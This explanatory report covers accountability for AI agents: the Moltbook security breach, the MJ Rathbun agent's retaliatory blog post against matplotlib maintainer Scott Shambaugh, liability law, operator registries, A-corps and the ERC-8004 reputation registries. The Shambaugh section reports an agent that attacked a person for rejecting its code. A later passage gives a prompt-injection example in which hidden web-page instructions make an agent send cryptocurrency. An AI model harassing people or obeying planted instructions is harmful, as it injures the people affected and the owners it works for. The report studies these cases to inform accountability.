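Wiz got in because Moltbook had published a database key in the code of its web pages and had not turned on the rules that restrict what such a key can do. With the key, an outsider could read and change every table in the database. Schlicht had written publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

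Moltbook's database tables held the API key of every registered agent, including the best-known agents with the highest karma. Anyone who copied a key could post and send messages as that agent. The tables also held the tokens used to claim ownership of agents, more than 17,000 owners' email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services. As a test, Wiz edited an existing post, and it could still edit posts after Moltbook's first repair.

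Moltbook closed the last security hole a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact on 31 January. The site then went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled all existing keys. Nobody can now use its records to show that an agent, or its owner, wrote a particular post before the reset. An outside site that had accepted an agent because of its karma could not have relied on the account or its score either, since an intruder could have taken over the one or edited the other.

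Even uncompromised keys would not have shown whether the poster was an AI. Moltbook had no way to check, and a person could post as an "agent" with a single web request. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed the agent verification to run large spam campaigns.

Investigators can sometimes group accounts by their behaviour instead. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in an early sample, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although Li's analysis of the comments' wording gave slight evidence against this. Even if Li is right, the timing doesn't identify that person.

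### Meta's purchase

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, Fortune reported. They joined Meta's AI research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*. Meta seems to have wanted Moltbook's identity system. The Meta executive Vishal Shah described "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners" in an internal post that Axios saw and TechRound quotes. This overstated Moltbook's verification, since the site had accepted a million accounts from one researcher.

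Within days, Moltbook had new terms of service. They make users fully responsible for what their agents do and give agents no legal rights, Digital Today reports. The terms may help Meta if a user sues it. They help a stranger harmed by an agent much less, because the stranger never agreed to them and still has to find the user.

### Who wrote the agents' constitutions?

In Moltbook's first days, some of its agents appeared to set up governments. The blogger topherhunt wrote in *72 hours of AI civilization* that they had "independently developed" a constitutional republic with a draft bill of rights. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that opened a forum called "The Claw Republic" and called it the first government of agents. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) describes the Church of Molt, a lobster-themed religion, as an agent-created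 community with "collectively authored governance", but acknowledges that people may have written some posts on such platforms.

A person who orders an agent to publish something is much easier to hold responsible than one who leaves an agent running and later finds out what it published.

Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by a person. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classes accounts that score below 0.5 as autonomous and treats scores above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1 and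 the rest fell in between.

Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had made headlines, such as AI consciousness and Crustafarianism, the religion of the Church of Molt. None of these posts came from a clearly autonomous account, and the one on Crustafarianism came from an irregular account.

Constitutions were not among the six themes, so this is only indirect evidence about them. The method also has a serious weakness, because it measures when an agent posts, not where its ideas come from. An owner could write "found a republic" in an agent's settings and leave it to post every four hours, and Li would count the agent as autonomous. An agent that nobody was prompting could also look human-directed if it ran on a laptop that went to sleep at odd times.

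Li tests the method mainly against Moltbook's shutdown. In the first six hours after Moltbook returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to people hurrying to reconnect their agents. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that agents with regular timing came back first because they needed no manual work. The two claims contradict each other, and the second is hard to reconcile with Li's statement that every agent needed a new key.

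Other evidence suggests that people at least set the direction. *When Agents Talk* explains that owners write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Alexander looked for prompts that owners had disclosed and found only a few, mostly variants of "go viral" or "be crazy". The owner of the agent behind Crustafarianism said that the religion came about "while I slept", which Alexander doubts. But he points out that comments arrived too fast for people to have typed them all, and that his own agent wrote similar comments when he let it join.

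AI models probably wrote most of the words, and people probably supplied the settings and often the idea. Without the prompts behind the Claw Republic, nobody can tell how much of it was the agent's own work. There is also little sign that any of these charters governed anything. After four days, Alexander found a "graveyard of abandoned projects", most of which had attracted nobody but their founder. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a post whose author asked agents to repeat its message and found that seven synchronised accounts, probably one person's, produced most of the copies. The message died out when those accounts stopped repeating it.

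### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change that it claimed would make some of the library's code run faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib's maintainers wanted a human who understood each contribution to take responsibility for it, and had set this task aside for newcomers.

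The agent responded by publishing a blog post about Shambaugh. It had searched his past contributions for material, and it accused him of being prejudiced against AI and of protecting his position out of insecurity. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

The attack was easy to trace to an account, because the agent had posted a link to it from its own account on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share their code. But the account did not show who operated the agent. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and about a week later someone did.

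The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They also shared the agent's settings, which included lines telling it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. An explanation on the agent's own blog showed that the person who wrote in controlled the account, but they gave no name. The operator came forward only because they chose to write in, and Shambaugh still had no one he could sue. He thought the agent had most likely acted without instructions, partly because it had been active around the clock for more than two days.

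GitHub hosted both the account and the blog, so it could remove the post or suspend the account. Its terms allow accounts for automated programs if a person provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the program does. GitHub could give that address and its connection records to a court, although the address may not identify anyone. American courts also generally want some evidence of a valid claim before they order a service to identify an anonymous writer. Deleting the account would have destroyed evidence, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account.

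The companies that supplied the AI models could have cut the agent off, but the operator had switched between several of them so that none saw everything the agent did. OpenClaw runs on its user's own machine, so its developers could not shut the agent down.

Harassment by AI agents may become more common. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias linked to Shambaugh's account and asked whether anyone was collecting similar examples (Matias (2026)).

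### When the operator is known

If the operator had signed with a real name, Shambaugh would at least have had someone to sue. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance actuaries, writes that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, writes that an agent a company has configured may count as that company's authorised representative or tool.

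In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what its chatbot told customers. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy did not allow late claims, and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but most judges would probably reject the argument too.

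Since January 2026, a California statute has barred a similar defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else shares the blame.

A known operator can still win in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. It was clear that OpenAI ran ChatGPT, but a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because the host had not shown that it was negligent and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. Shambaugh would have similar difficulty showing negligence if the operator never read the post, although he could argue that it was careless to tell an agent not to back down and then leave it unsupervised.

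Legal liability is less clear when a third party manipulates the agent. Tech Policy Press gives the example of hidden instructions on a web page that make an agent send $500 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. The stranger is the obvious culprit but probably the hardest to find, which leaves the user, the agent's developer and the website to argue over who bears the loss.

### Checks, registers and logs

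"Know Your Agent" proposals adapt the "know your customer" checks that banks run on new clients. Trulioo, an identity-checking company, and PayOS, a payments start-up, published one version in 2025. In it, a checking firm verifies the developer behind an agent, makes a fixed record of the agent's code and obtains the user's permission. The firm then issues a "digital agent passport" that shops can look up. A company with a million customers can spread the cost of these checks, but for a lone developer selling $40 datasets, the paperwork could cost more than the business earns.

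These checks suit commercial assistants, where the company that builds the agent usually runs it too. They would have done little for Shambaugh, because checking OpenClaw's developer would not have shown who downloaded the software and wrote MJ Rathbun's settings.

Registering operators would solve that problem in theory. Anyone who ran an agent would give a verified name to a registry, and the agent would carry a registration number. An operator planning fraud would register falsely or not at all, so the scheme depends on websites and payment companies turning unregistered agents away. That would also shut out honest hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers, whom Chan and colleagues worry about.

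A registry could keep operators' names secret and release them only under a court order. The writer could then pursue the swimming-pool seller without every shop learning every operator's name. But somebody would have to protect the list from leaks, and Moltbook's database exposed tens of thousands of email addresses within days of the site's opening.

Registers also go out of date. An agent with a prepaid server and money in a wallet could keep trading after its owner had died, and its registration would still look valid. Requiring yearly renewal would eventually catch such cases, provided others stopped dealing with agents whose registration had lapsed. Meanwhile, anyone the agent had cheated could try to claim against the owner's estate, if there was one.

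If the operator of a commercial assistant keeps an audit log of which customer gave each instruction and what the agent then did, an investigator can trace a bad order to the right person. The European Union's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, though an agent that buys cameras would not normally count as high-risk. Logs only help if the operator keeps them honestly, and a guilty operator has good reason not to. They can also reveal a lot about innocent customers.

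The US government has an easier version of the problem. At a defence conference on 10 August 2026, Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US Intelligence Community, called for a common identity system covering people, devices and AI agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) likens this to a digital birth certificate. Under a policy called Zero Trust, government networks give each user and device as little access as possible and check them repeatedly. Agents need broad access to work independently, so Cossa wants to identify each agent before deciding what it may access. He acknowledged that agencies had no unified system for this and planned to begin trials in the autumn.

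Cossa's plan has a good chance of working because American intelligence agencies own their networks and can refuse any agent without an ID. They also know whom they employ, so anonymity is hardly an issue. The open internet has no owner who can refuse agents this way, and an ID that only those agencies recognise would not help someone outside them, such as a travel writer.

### The algorithmic corporation

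In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of legal entity and distinguish two problems of identification. The "thin" problem is tying each action by an AI to a human who can answer for it. The "thick" problem is picking out a single AI agent with stable goals from many copies and shared models, so that the law can influence the agent itself. They expect the thick problem to grow as people supervise agents less closely.

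Their solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If the swimming-pool seller were an A-corp, the writer could claim her $40 from its funds without first working out which copy of which model had compiled the table. A public record would also name the A-corp's human owners.

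Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve the thick problem largely by themselves. An AI that controls an A-corp needs the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to share control only with AI systems that have the same goals, and to avoid lawsuits that would drain the funds. Over time, they argue, each A-corp should behave like a single agent with consistent aims.

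This assumes AI systems that plan ahead and care about keeping resources. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which started a feud over a rejected code change, may not care much about losing money. The first part of the proposal does not depend on this assumption, since a court can seize an A-corp's money whatever the AI wants.

However, claimants can recover money from an A-corp only if it has some. An owner could put $50 into an A-corp, let it take $50,000 in orders and move the proceeds elsewhere before customers complained. Ordinary shell companies already allow this, and A-corps would be cheaper to run because they need no staff. Lawmakers could require a minimum deposit or insurance, but that would again burden small developers most. Owners could also pay stand-ins to hide their identity, as some company owners do now, while honest owners would lose their anonymity.

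An A-corp could answer for an agent with no living principal. When an owner dies, the corporation keeps its property and debts, and the heirs inherit the shares. A creditor could still sue it, and a court could wind it up. Legislatures would first have to create A-corps, and then someone would have to make agents use them. MJ Rathbun's operator, who did not want to give a name even to apologise, would probably not have registered one.

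## How do reputation tools record what an agent has done?

A buyer doesn't need to know who operates an agent if it can see how the agent's earlier jobs turned out. The travel writer could not trace the swimming-pool seller, but fifty complaints from earlier customers would have put her off buying. Somebody has to collect those complaints, attach them to the right agent and stop the seller from deleting them.

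The main attempt to record what agents have done without a company in charge is ERC-8004, a standard for smart contracts on Ethereum. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), who work at the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation and Google, published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025. The contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on Base and BNB Smart Chain, two blockchains that run the same kind of program. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on these three chains by 13 May, though most were placeholders.

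ERC-8004 has an Identity Registry, which lists agents, and a Reputation Registry, which holds ratings of them. A planned Validation Registry would hold the results of independent checks on the agents' work.

### An agent's entry

Registering an agent creates a token, an item on the blockchain with one owner at a time, who can sell it or give it away. The token's number, the blockchain and the registry's address on that blockchain together identify the agent. The token points to a registration file, which the owner can change at any time. This file gives the agent's name and description, the addresses of its services (such as an A2A card or an MCP server) and any entries the agent claims to have on other blockchains. The registry does not check these claims.

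The owner can authorise other addresses to manage the entry. ERC-8004 calls them "operators", though they need not belong to the people who run the agent. The entry can also name a wallet for payments. To change it, the owner needs a signature from the new wallet, which prevents an agent from passing off a stranger's wallet as its own.

### One rating from submission to use

Suppose the swimming-pool seller has an entry on Base, and the writer's agent wants to warn other buyers.

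1. The writer's agent can prepare a file about the job. The file has to identify the seller, the reviewer, the date and the rating. It may also name the task and include proof of payment, such as the transaction number of the $40 payment. The agent puts the file online and computes its hash.
2. The agent sends the Reputation Registry the seller's number, a value and a number of decimals. It can add two tags, which are short labels that say what the value measures, and the file's address and hash.
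3. The registry rejects the rating if it comes from the seller's owner or managers. It accepts a rating from any other address, without checking that the reviewer ever bought anything.
4. The registry stores the value, the decimals and the tags. The file's address and hash go into the blockchain's event log, which ordinary software can read but other smart contracts cannot.
5. A later buyer asks the registry for a summary. The buyer has to list the reviewers it wants to count and can also choose tags. The registry returns the number of matching ratings and their average.

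Smart contracts work with whole numbers, so a rating is stored as a whole-number value and a number of decimals. The rating is the value divided by 10 to the power of the decimals, so 9977 with two decimals means 99.77. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, written for developers, uses that example for the percentage of time a service was online. The same field can hold a response time of 560 milliseconds, revenue of $560 or a trading loss of 3.2%. For star ratings, the guide suggests the tag "starred" and 20 points per star, so one star is recorded as 20.

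Reviewers can write anything in the tags. In SATI's list, "tradingYield" is for the return a trading agent has earned. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a real record from Base, dated 1 June, with a value of 90 under that tag. According to the attached file, the reviewer looked at the agent's registration and checked that it was present and responsive. A program that relied on the tag would misread the 90 as a 90% return.

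The contract stores no official score, so two honest buyers can get different averages for the same agent. Suppose the seller has four records. Two earlier customers rated it 100 and 90 under the tag "starred", the writer gave it 20 under the same tag, and a fourth reviewer recorded revenue of $560 under "revenues". A buyer who counts only the first two customers gets 95, and one who adds the writer gets 70. A buyer who ignores the tags and averages all four records gets 192.5, which mixes dollars with ratings.

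The buyer has to list the reviewers to include because fake reviewers can easily inflate an average over everyone. But the buyer can still enter the address of every reviewer on record, and one new to the market may not know which reviewers to leave out.

### Revoked ratings and sold agents

Only the reviewer can revoke a rating. A revoked rating is marked as revoked and left out of the summary, but anyone can still look it up. The seller cannot remove a complaint but can attach a response, such as proof of a refund. Other parties can respond too, for instance to flag a rating as spam. The reviewer's power to revoke gives her and the seller something to bargain over. The seller could offer to return the $40 if she revokes her rating, and buyers who check only the summary would never know about the bad table.

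The ban on rating your own agent applies only to addresses listed as its owner or managers, so an owner can still give it a good rating from a new address. Someone who has sold an agent can also rate it, because the rule covers only whoever controls the entry at the time.

Ratings are tied to the agent's number, so they stay with the token when it is transferred. Someone who buys an agent with an excellent record gets that record too, even if they plan to run different software under its name. Users can find the sale on the blockchain, but they can't tell from the average rating that it happened. The registry clears the payment wallet at the sale, and the new owner has to prove control of a wallet before listing it.

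ERC-8004's records are public. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that they permanently show which agents deal with which clients. A law firm, for example, may not want rivals to see which research agents it hires. ACTA would let an agent prove a fact about itself, such as an audit score, without revealing those dealings.

### Why the designers left scoring open

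De Rossi and colleagues said they kept the data stored on the blockchain to a minimum because storing it costs money. They also wanted other companies to compete at turning the records into scores, audits and insurance, using more sophisticated methods than a smart contract could run cheaply. A later version on Ethereum's website for proposals says the standard's contribution is to make the ratings public in one shared format. Its designers expected others to build systems that also rate the reviewers.

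Buyers also want different things. A trading firm may care most about response time, and the travel writer about accuracy. Any official formula would have to use the same weights for every buyer, and sellers would soon learn to game it.

Some developers object even to an optional average. In the public discussion thread for the *ERC-8004* standard, the developer of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, describes his own version of the registries, whose contract by design does not compute an average. Each rating includes the hash of a published document that explains how the reviewer scores, so a buyer can count only reviewers who used rules it has read.

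The case for open scoring depends on good scoring services being available. Xiong and colleagues argue that the system of rated reviewers the designers expected does not yet exist. They propose that the standard itself include a list of tags with fixed units and ranges, and a summary based on the median, which one extreme rating cannot shift much. They would also require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, which hardly any ratings do now. Buyers could still compute their own scores, but those who didn't want to would have a safer default.

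### Checking the work itself

A rating is one customer's opinion, whereas the Validation Registry would record checks by someone other than the customer. In the version on Ethereum's website, the agent's owner or manager names a validator and supplies a link to the job's inputs and outputs, with a hash of them. The validator examines the work and posts a result from 0 to 100. The validator can post again later, for instance to replace a provisional result with a final one.

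The seller thus chooses its own validator. As with ratings, a buyer has to decide whose results to count. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, warns that a single validator may be bribed or collude with the agent. It would let a network of independent validators do the validation.

ERC-8004's designers had three kinds of check in mind.

A second party can check a job by running it again and comparing the results. The parties put up a stake, a deposit that they lose if the comparison shows they cheated. If a worker saves $5 each time it fakes a job, and one job in ten is checked, it gets away with an average of nine fakes, worth $45, for each one that is caught. The stake therefore has to be more than $45 for cheating to lose money on average.

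Repeating a whole job can be expensive. In the same discussion thread, AgentChain's developers describe a system for checking AI computations that repeats only a tiny part of the job. The worker locks up a stake and posts its result, and anyone then has at least 24 hours to dispute it. If someone does, the system divides the computation into eight parts and finds the first part on which the two sides disagree. It then divides that part into eight, and so on. Eleven rounds are enough to narrow four billion steps down to one, which a smart contract can check by itself. The loser forfeits its stake. AgentChain's connection to the Validation Registry runs on a test network.

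This only works if an honest repeat gives the same answer. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned off, different chips can round numbers differently and produce different text. Both sides would have to agree in advance on the randomness settings and the type of chip.

The worker supplies a short **cryptographic proof** that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the work, and a zero-knowledge proof can also keep the model secret. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. According to *What is ERC-8004?* by Eco, a payments company, such proofs are already practical for small models, and developers are still working on proofs for larger ones.

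**Secure hardware** uses the remote attestation described earlier. The worker's program runs in a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to tamper with. Eco considers this the most mature of the three methods. It adds little to the cost of the job, but buyers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has broken into the protected area.

All three methods show that a program ran as promised, but a program can do that and still make up entry fees, so they might not have caught the bad table of swimming pools. A validator would do better to phone a random sample of the pools. If 300 of the 3,000 had closed, 30 calls would have about a 96% chance of including at least one closed pool.

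Some validators already sell this kind of judgment. Later in the *ERC-8004* thread, one developer describes his validator, which reviews proposed trades and signs a verdict on each, such as "caution" with a score of 78. A smart contract can take a validator's stake for a wrong calculation, but it has no comparable way to tell whether an opinion was wrong. The developer therefore wants such validators to publish their verdicts before the outcomes are known and then publish the results, including losses. His own record at the time was six wins and six losses. He also wants a standard tag for each type of check, because a buyer could otherwise mistake an opinion scored 78 for a verified computation.

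### Revisions and deployment

ERC-8004's feedback rules changed a lot before its launch. In the August 2025 draft, the blockchain recorded only that a seller had authorised a customer to leave feedback. The rating was in a file that the customer published. The next version put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the seller's signed authorisation. The version that launched in January 2026 allows almost any number and no longer requires authorisation.

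When sellers had to authorise each rating, only customers they had accepted could rate them, which kept out outside spammers. But a seller could authorise its own fake customers, and it had a reason to withhold authorisation from a real customer it expected to complain. Now that the authorisation has been dropped, a seller can't block a real customer's rating this way, but strangers who never hired it can rate it too.

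The standard was still officially a draft on 6 October 2026, according to Eco, so its text may change again. Eco reports that a second version is under way, with closer MCP support, ratings that smart contracts can use more easily and a standard format for proof of x402 payment.

The Validation Registry has probably not launched on any of the main Ethereum-type networks. In late April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, while the standard's working group settled how to handle secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no live version on the three chains they studied up to 13 May. The official list of contracts added the 0G blockchain on 11 June, with identity and reputation registries but no validation registry (0G Labs, 2026). There has been no sign of an official launch since then. Unofficial versions may be further along, since aibtcdev's *ERC-8004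 Stacks Contracts* adapts all three registries to the Stacks blockchain and has contracts on its main network.

### Other ways to keep a record

**Marketplace ratings.** A marketplace that handles the payments has a record of who bought what, so it can accept ratings only from real customers and remove fake ones. It also computes the score and can change the formula at any time. Eco gives OpenAI's directory of custom chatbots as an example. OpenAI reviews the listings and curates the ratings, and each listing is tied to an OpenAI account. A developer who leaves such a marketplace usually has to start again without ratings. Moltbook was unusual in offering its agents' karma to other sites.

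**Ratings by type of task.** Suppose an agent has 200 ratings for translation that average 95 and two for legal research that average 20. Its overall average is 94, which would mislead someone looking for legal research. Separate scores for each type of task would prevent this, but two ratings are too few to rely on. A common compromise is to treat the overall average as a handful of extra ratings, say five, in each category. The agent's score for legal research is then (5 × 94 + 2 × 20) ÷ 7, or about 73. As more legal ratings come in, the score will depend less on the translation work.

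ERC-8004's tags can separate ratings in this way if reviewers use the same words for the same work and agree on how narrow each category should be. A broad tag like "data" would combine ratings of the swimming-pool table with ratings of stock prices, but one as narrow as "swimming-pool data" might never get a second rating.

Several companies read ERC-8004's public ratings and publish their own scores, as credit bureaus do with loan histories. QuickNode (2026), which runs a website for browsing ERC-8004 entries, counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 whose main tag is on its approved list. Xiong and colleagues mention Helixa, which ignores the registry's average and gives agents on Base its own "Cred Score" from 0 to 100.

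Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) is stricter. Clicks trusts only reviewers it has approved, and they must follow its scale and tags. It may cap or ignore a rating that breaks these rules, or move the rated agent to its "COLD" tier. The last option seems unfair, since an agent could lose its standing when a reviewer uses the wrong scale or tags.

AgentBond, a two-person project on a test network, scores sellers on job outcomes rather than customer reviews. As its developers explain in the discussion thread, a seller deposits its own money before taking a job, and the buyer's payment waits in escrow. The score depends on how many jobs the seller has completed, how much money they involved, how disputes ended and whether the seller has ever lost its deposit. A seller could still fake this record, although the developers write that nobody can because every part of it is a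 blockchain transaction. It could hire itself from a second wallet, approve its own work and get back both payment and deposit. The fake jobs would cost it some fees and tie up its money for a while, so they would be more expensive than fake reviews.

| Design | Who may rate | Evidence required | Who computes the score | Can it move between platforms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Any address except the agent's owner and managers | None; proof of payment is optional | Each reader | Yes, any platform can read the ratings |
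| Marketplace ratings | The marketplace's users | Up to the marketplace, often a purchase | The marketplace | Rarely |
| Ratings by type of task | Up to whoever collects them | The type of task, besides any other evidence | Whoever collects them, one score per type | Only where platforms use the same types |
| Private scores | Anyone ERC-8004 allows, but the service chooses whom to count | Up to the service | The service | The ratings can; the score only where others accept it |
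| AgentBond | Nobody directly | A job paid through its escrow | A smart contract | In principle, by copying the score into ERC-8004 |

An agent's ERC-8004 ratings do not automatically carry over from one blockchain to another. Each chain has its own registry, and an agent's claim to own an entry on another chain is unverified. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes that owners link their entries with a signature so that a scoring service can combine the records. Penalties would stay with the agent even if its owner later removed the link. But linking is optional, so an owner would have an incentive to leave out an entry with a bad record.

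## Do the scores recorded so far mean anything?

By 13 May 2026, reviewers had left about 155,000 ratings in ERC-8004's registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Xiong and colleagues collected these ratings, the files they link to and the x402 payments on Base, and concluded that a buyer could not rely on an agent's average rating. Most of their evidence is strong, but their most striking result, that 59% to 91% of reviewers look like false identities, depending on the chain, is less certain than it sounds.

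### What is in the registries

The three chains had 173,473 registered agents, but few were ready to be hired. Only about 12,000 had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. They made up 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the count includes any declared service, even if nothing responds at its address. The count may also leave out some working agents, because a file had to contain one exact line of text to be valid. A quarter of the agents on Base had a file that failed this test.

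More than half of the entries on Ethereum and over a third of those on Base had never pointed to a file. Owners who fill in an empty entry usually do so within a day, so the rest will probably stay empty. On BSC most entries have a file, but many of the files are copies. 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

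Some platforms register agents in bulk and hand them out later, so an empty entry is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 entries to separate addresses.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
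| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

More than half of the agents on Base had a rating, a higher share than on the other two, but 11,800 of those rated agents had no registration file. A buyer could not have learned from their entries what these agents did or how to reach them, so it is unclear what the reviewers were rating.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a usable average. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few false ratings must not move the average far. Each rating must come from a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent. Manipulating the average must cost more than a cheat could gain.

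### Ratings on different scales

On Base, 764 of the recorded values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. A buyer can easily spot values above 100, but values between 0 and 100 are harder to interpret because a 1 may mean one point out of 100 or "yes". Reviewers on Base used the tag "miner-vouch" 957 times, always with the value 1, and the tag "trade" 2,946 times, always with the value 0. An agent with one rating of 99 and one "miner-vouch" would average 50.

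Averaging only ratings with the same tag helps less than it should, because reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" range from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, so some reviewers were probably scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. Most ratings tagged "reachable" are 1, meaning "yes", but at least one reviewer entered 65.

Scores also disagree between chains. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, the two averages had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, leaving little variation to compare. But the same agents ranged from 40 to 100 on Base, so a buyer could learn almost nothing from a high BSC score about how reviewers on Base had rated the agent.

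### How few ratings move an average

Suppose the seller of the swimming-pool table has two ratings that average 85, and buyers' agents hire only sellers with an average of at least 90. One more rating of 100 is enough, because (170 + 100) ÷ 3 = 90. A seller with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more ratings of 100, because (800 + 1,000) ÷ 20 = 90. An agent with n ratings that average m, where m is below 90, needs n × (90 − m) ÷ 10 more ratings of 100 to reach 90.

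A long record therefore gives some protection if no rating can exceed 100, but few agents have a long record. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC, and the median agent could reach a score of 90 with one more rating.

Lowering a high score takes fewer ratings than raising a low one, because 0 is much further from 90 than 100 is. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. If rivals could only give scores from 0 to 100, they would need 171 zeros to pull it below 90.

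The registry has no such limits. It accepts positive and negative values of up to 1 followed by 38 zeros, so one rating can do the work of hundreds. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target t, an attacker submits a single rating of

(n + 1) × t − n × m.

For the seller with ten ratings averaging 80 and a target of 90, the rating needed is 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, one rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero. The value an attacker needs grows with the number of ratings, but an agent would need about a trillion trillion trillion honest ratings before that value exceeded the registry's limit.

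These attacks work on a plain average over all reviewers and all tags, which the standard warns against. They don't affect a buyer who counts only reviewers on a chosen list, if the attacker isn't on it. A scoring service that ignores values outside 0 to 100, as QuickNode's does, stops the single huge rating but not the 171 zeros. Xiong and colleagues did not collect data on which scores buyers' agents use, so it isn't clear how many buyers these attacks would fool.

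### Ratings without evidence of a purchase

The share of ratings with neither proof of payment nor a task number was 98.7% on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC.

Reviewers might have bought something without including evidence of the purchase. Xiong and colleagues checked this on Base by looking for any payment a reviewer had made in the form x402 uses for USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever paid anyone this way, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

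This is good evidence that few reviewers were x402 customers of the agents they rated. It doesn't prove that the others invented their ratings, because they could have paid by card or from another wallet, or used a free service. Some may not have been customers at all. For example, a monitoring service can honestly report whether an agent is online without buying anything.

Even when a rating has a payment attached, it is hard for an outsider to verify that the reviewer paid the agent being rated. On Base, 669 ratings cite the number of an x402 payment. All but one of these payments went to the same escrow contract, which holds the money for every job on the Agent Commerce Protocol. The payment into escrow isn't labeled with the job it is for, and the address that eventually receives the money is usually not the one in the agent's ERC-8004 entry.

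### The price of a false rating

The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Submitting the 171 zeros would cost $0.46 at the Base price.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with the "value at stake", which they measure by the x402 payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents that could be matched to at least one payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74.

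But an agent's past income doesn't measure what a cheat would gain by changing its score. A false score earns money only if buyers look at it, choose a different seller because of it and pay before they see the work. The study has no data on any of these steps and doesn't identify anyone who lost money through a false score. Its payment figures also leave out all payments made through escrow, so some agents earned more than the figures show.

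The exact value hardly affects the conclusion, though, because a rating costs about a quarter of a cent and almost any gain would cover that. For now, the small sums involved limit the damage. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days up to early August 2026, worth about $639,000 in total, or an average of 5.5 cents each. Someone who used false scores to steal typical payments would need a great many victims to make much money.

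### Grouping reviewers by who funded them

A new wallet can't submit a rating until it holds some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee. Somebody usually has to send it that money, and the blockchain records the sender. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers under common control:

1. They found the address that first sent each reviewer the blockchain's currency.
2. They put reviewers with the same first funder into one group. If one reviewer had first funded another, they put both into the group of the original funder.
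3. They merged groups on different chains if the same address had funded them.
4. They left out funders that were smart contracts, which they regarded as shared infrastructure.

They flagged the grouped reviewers as Sybils, then removed those reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

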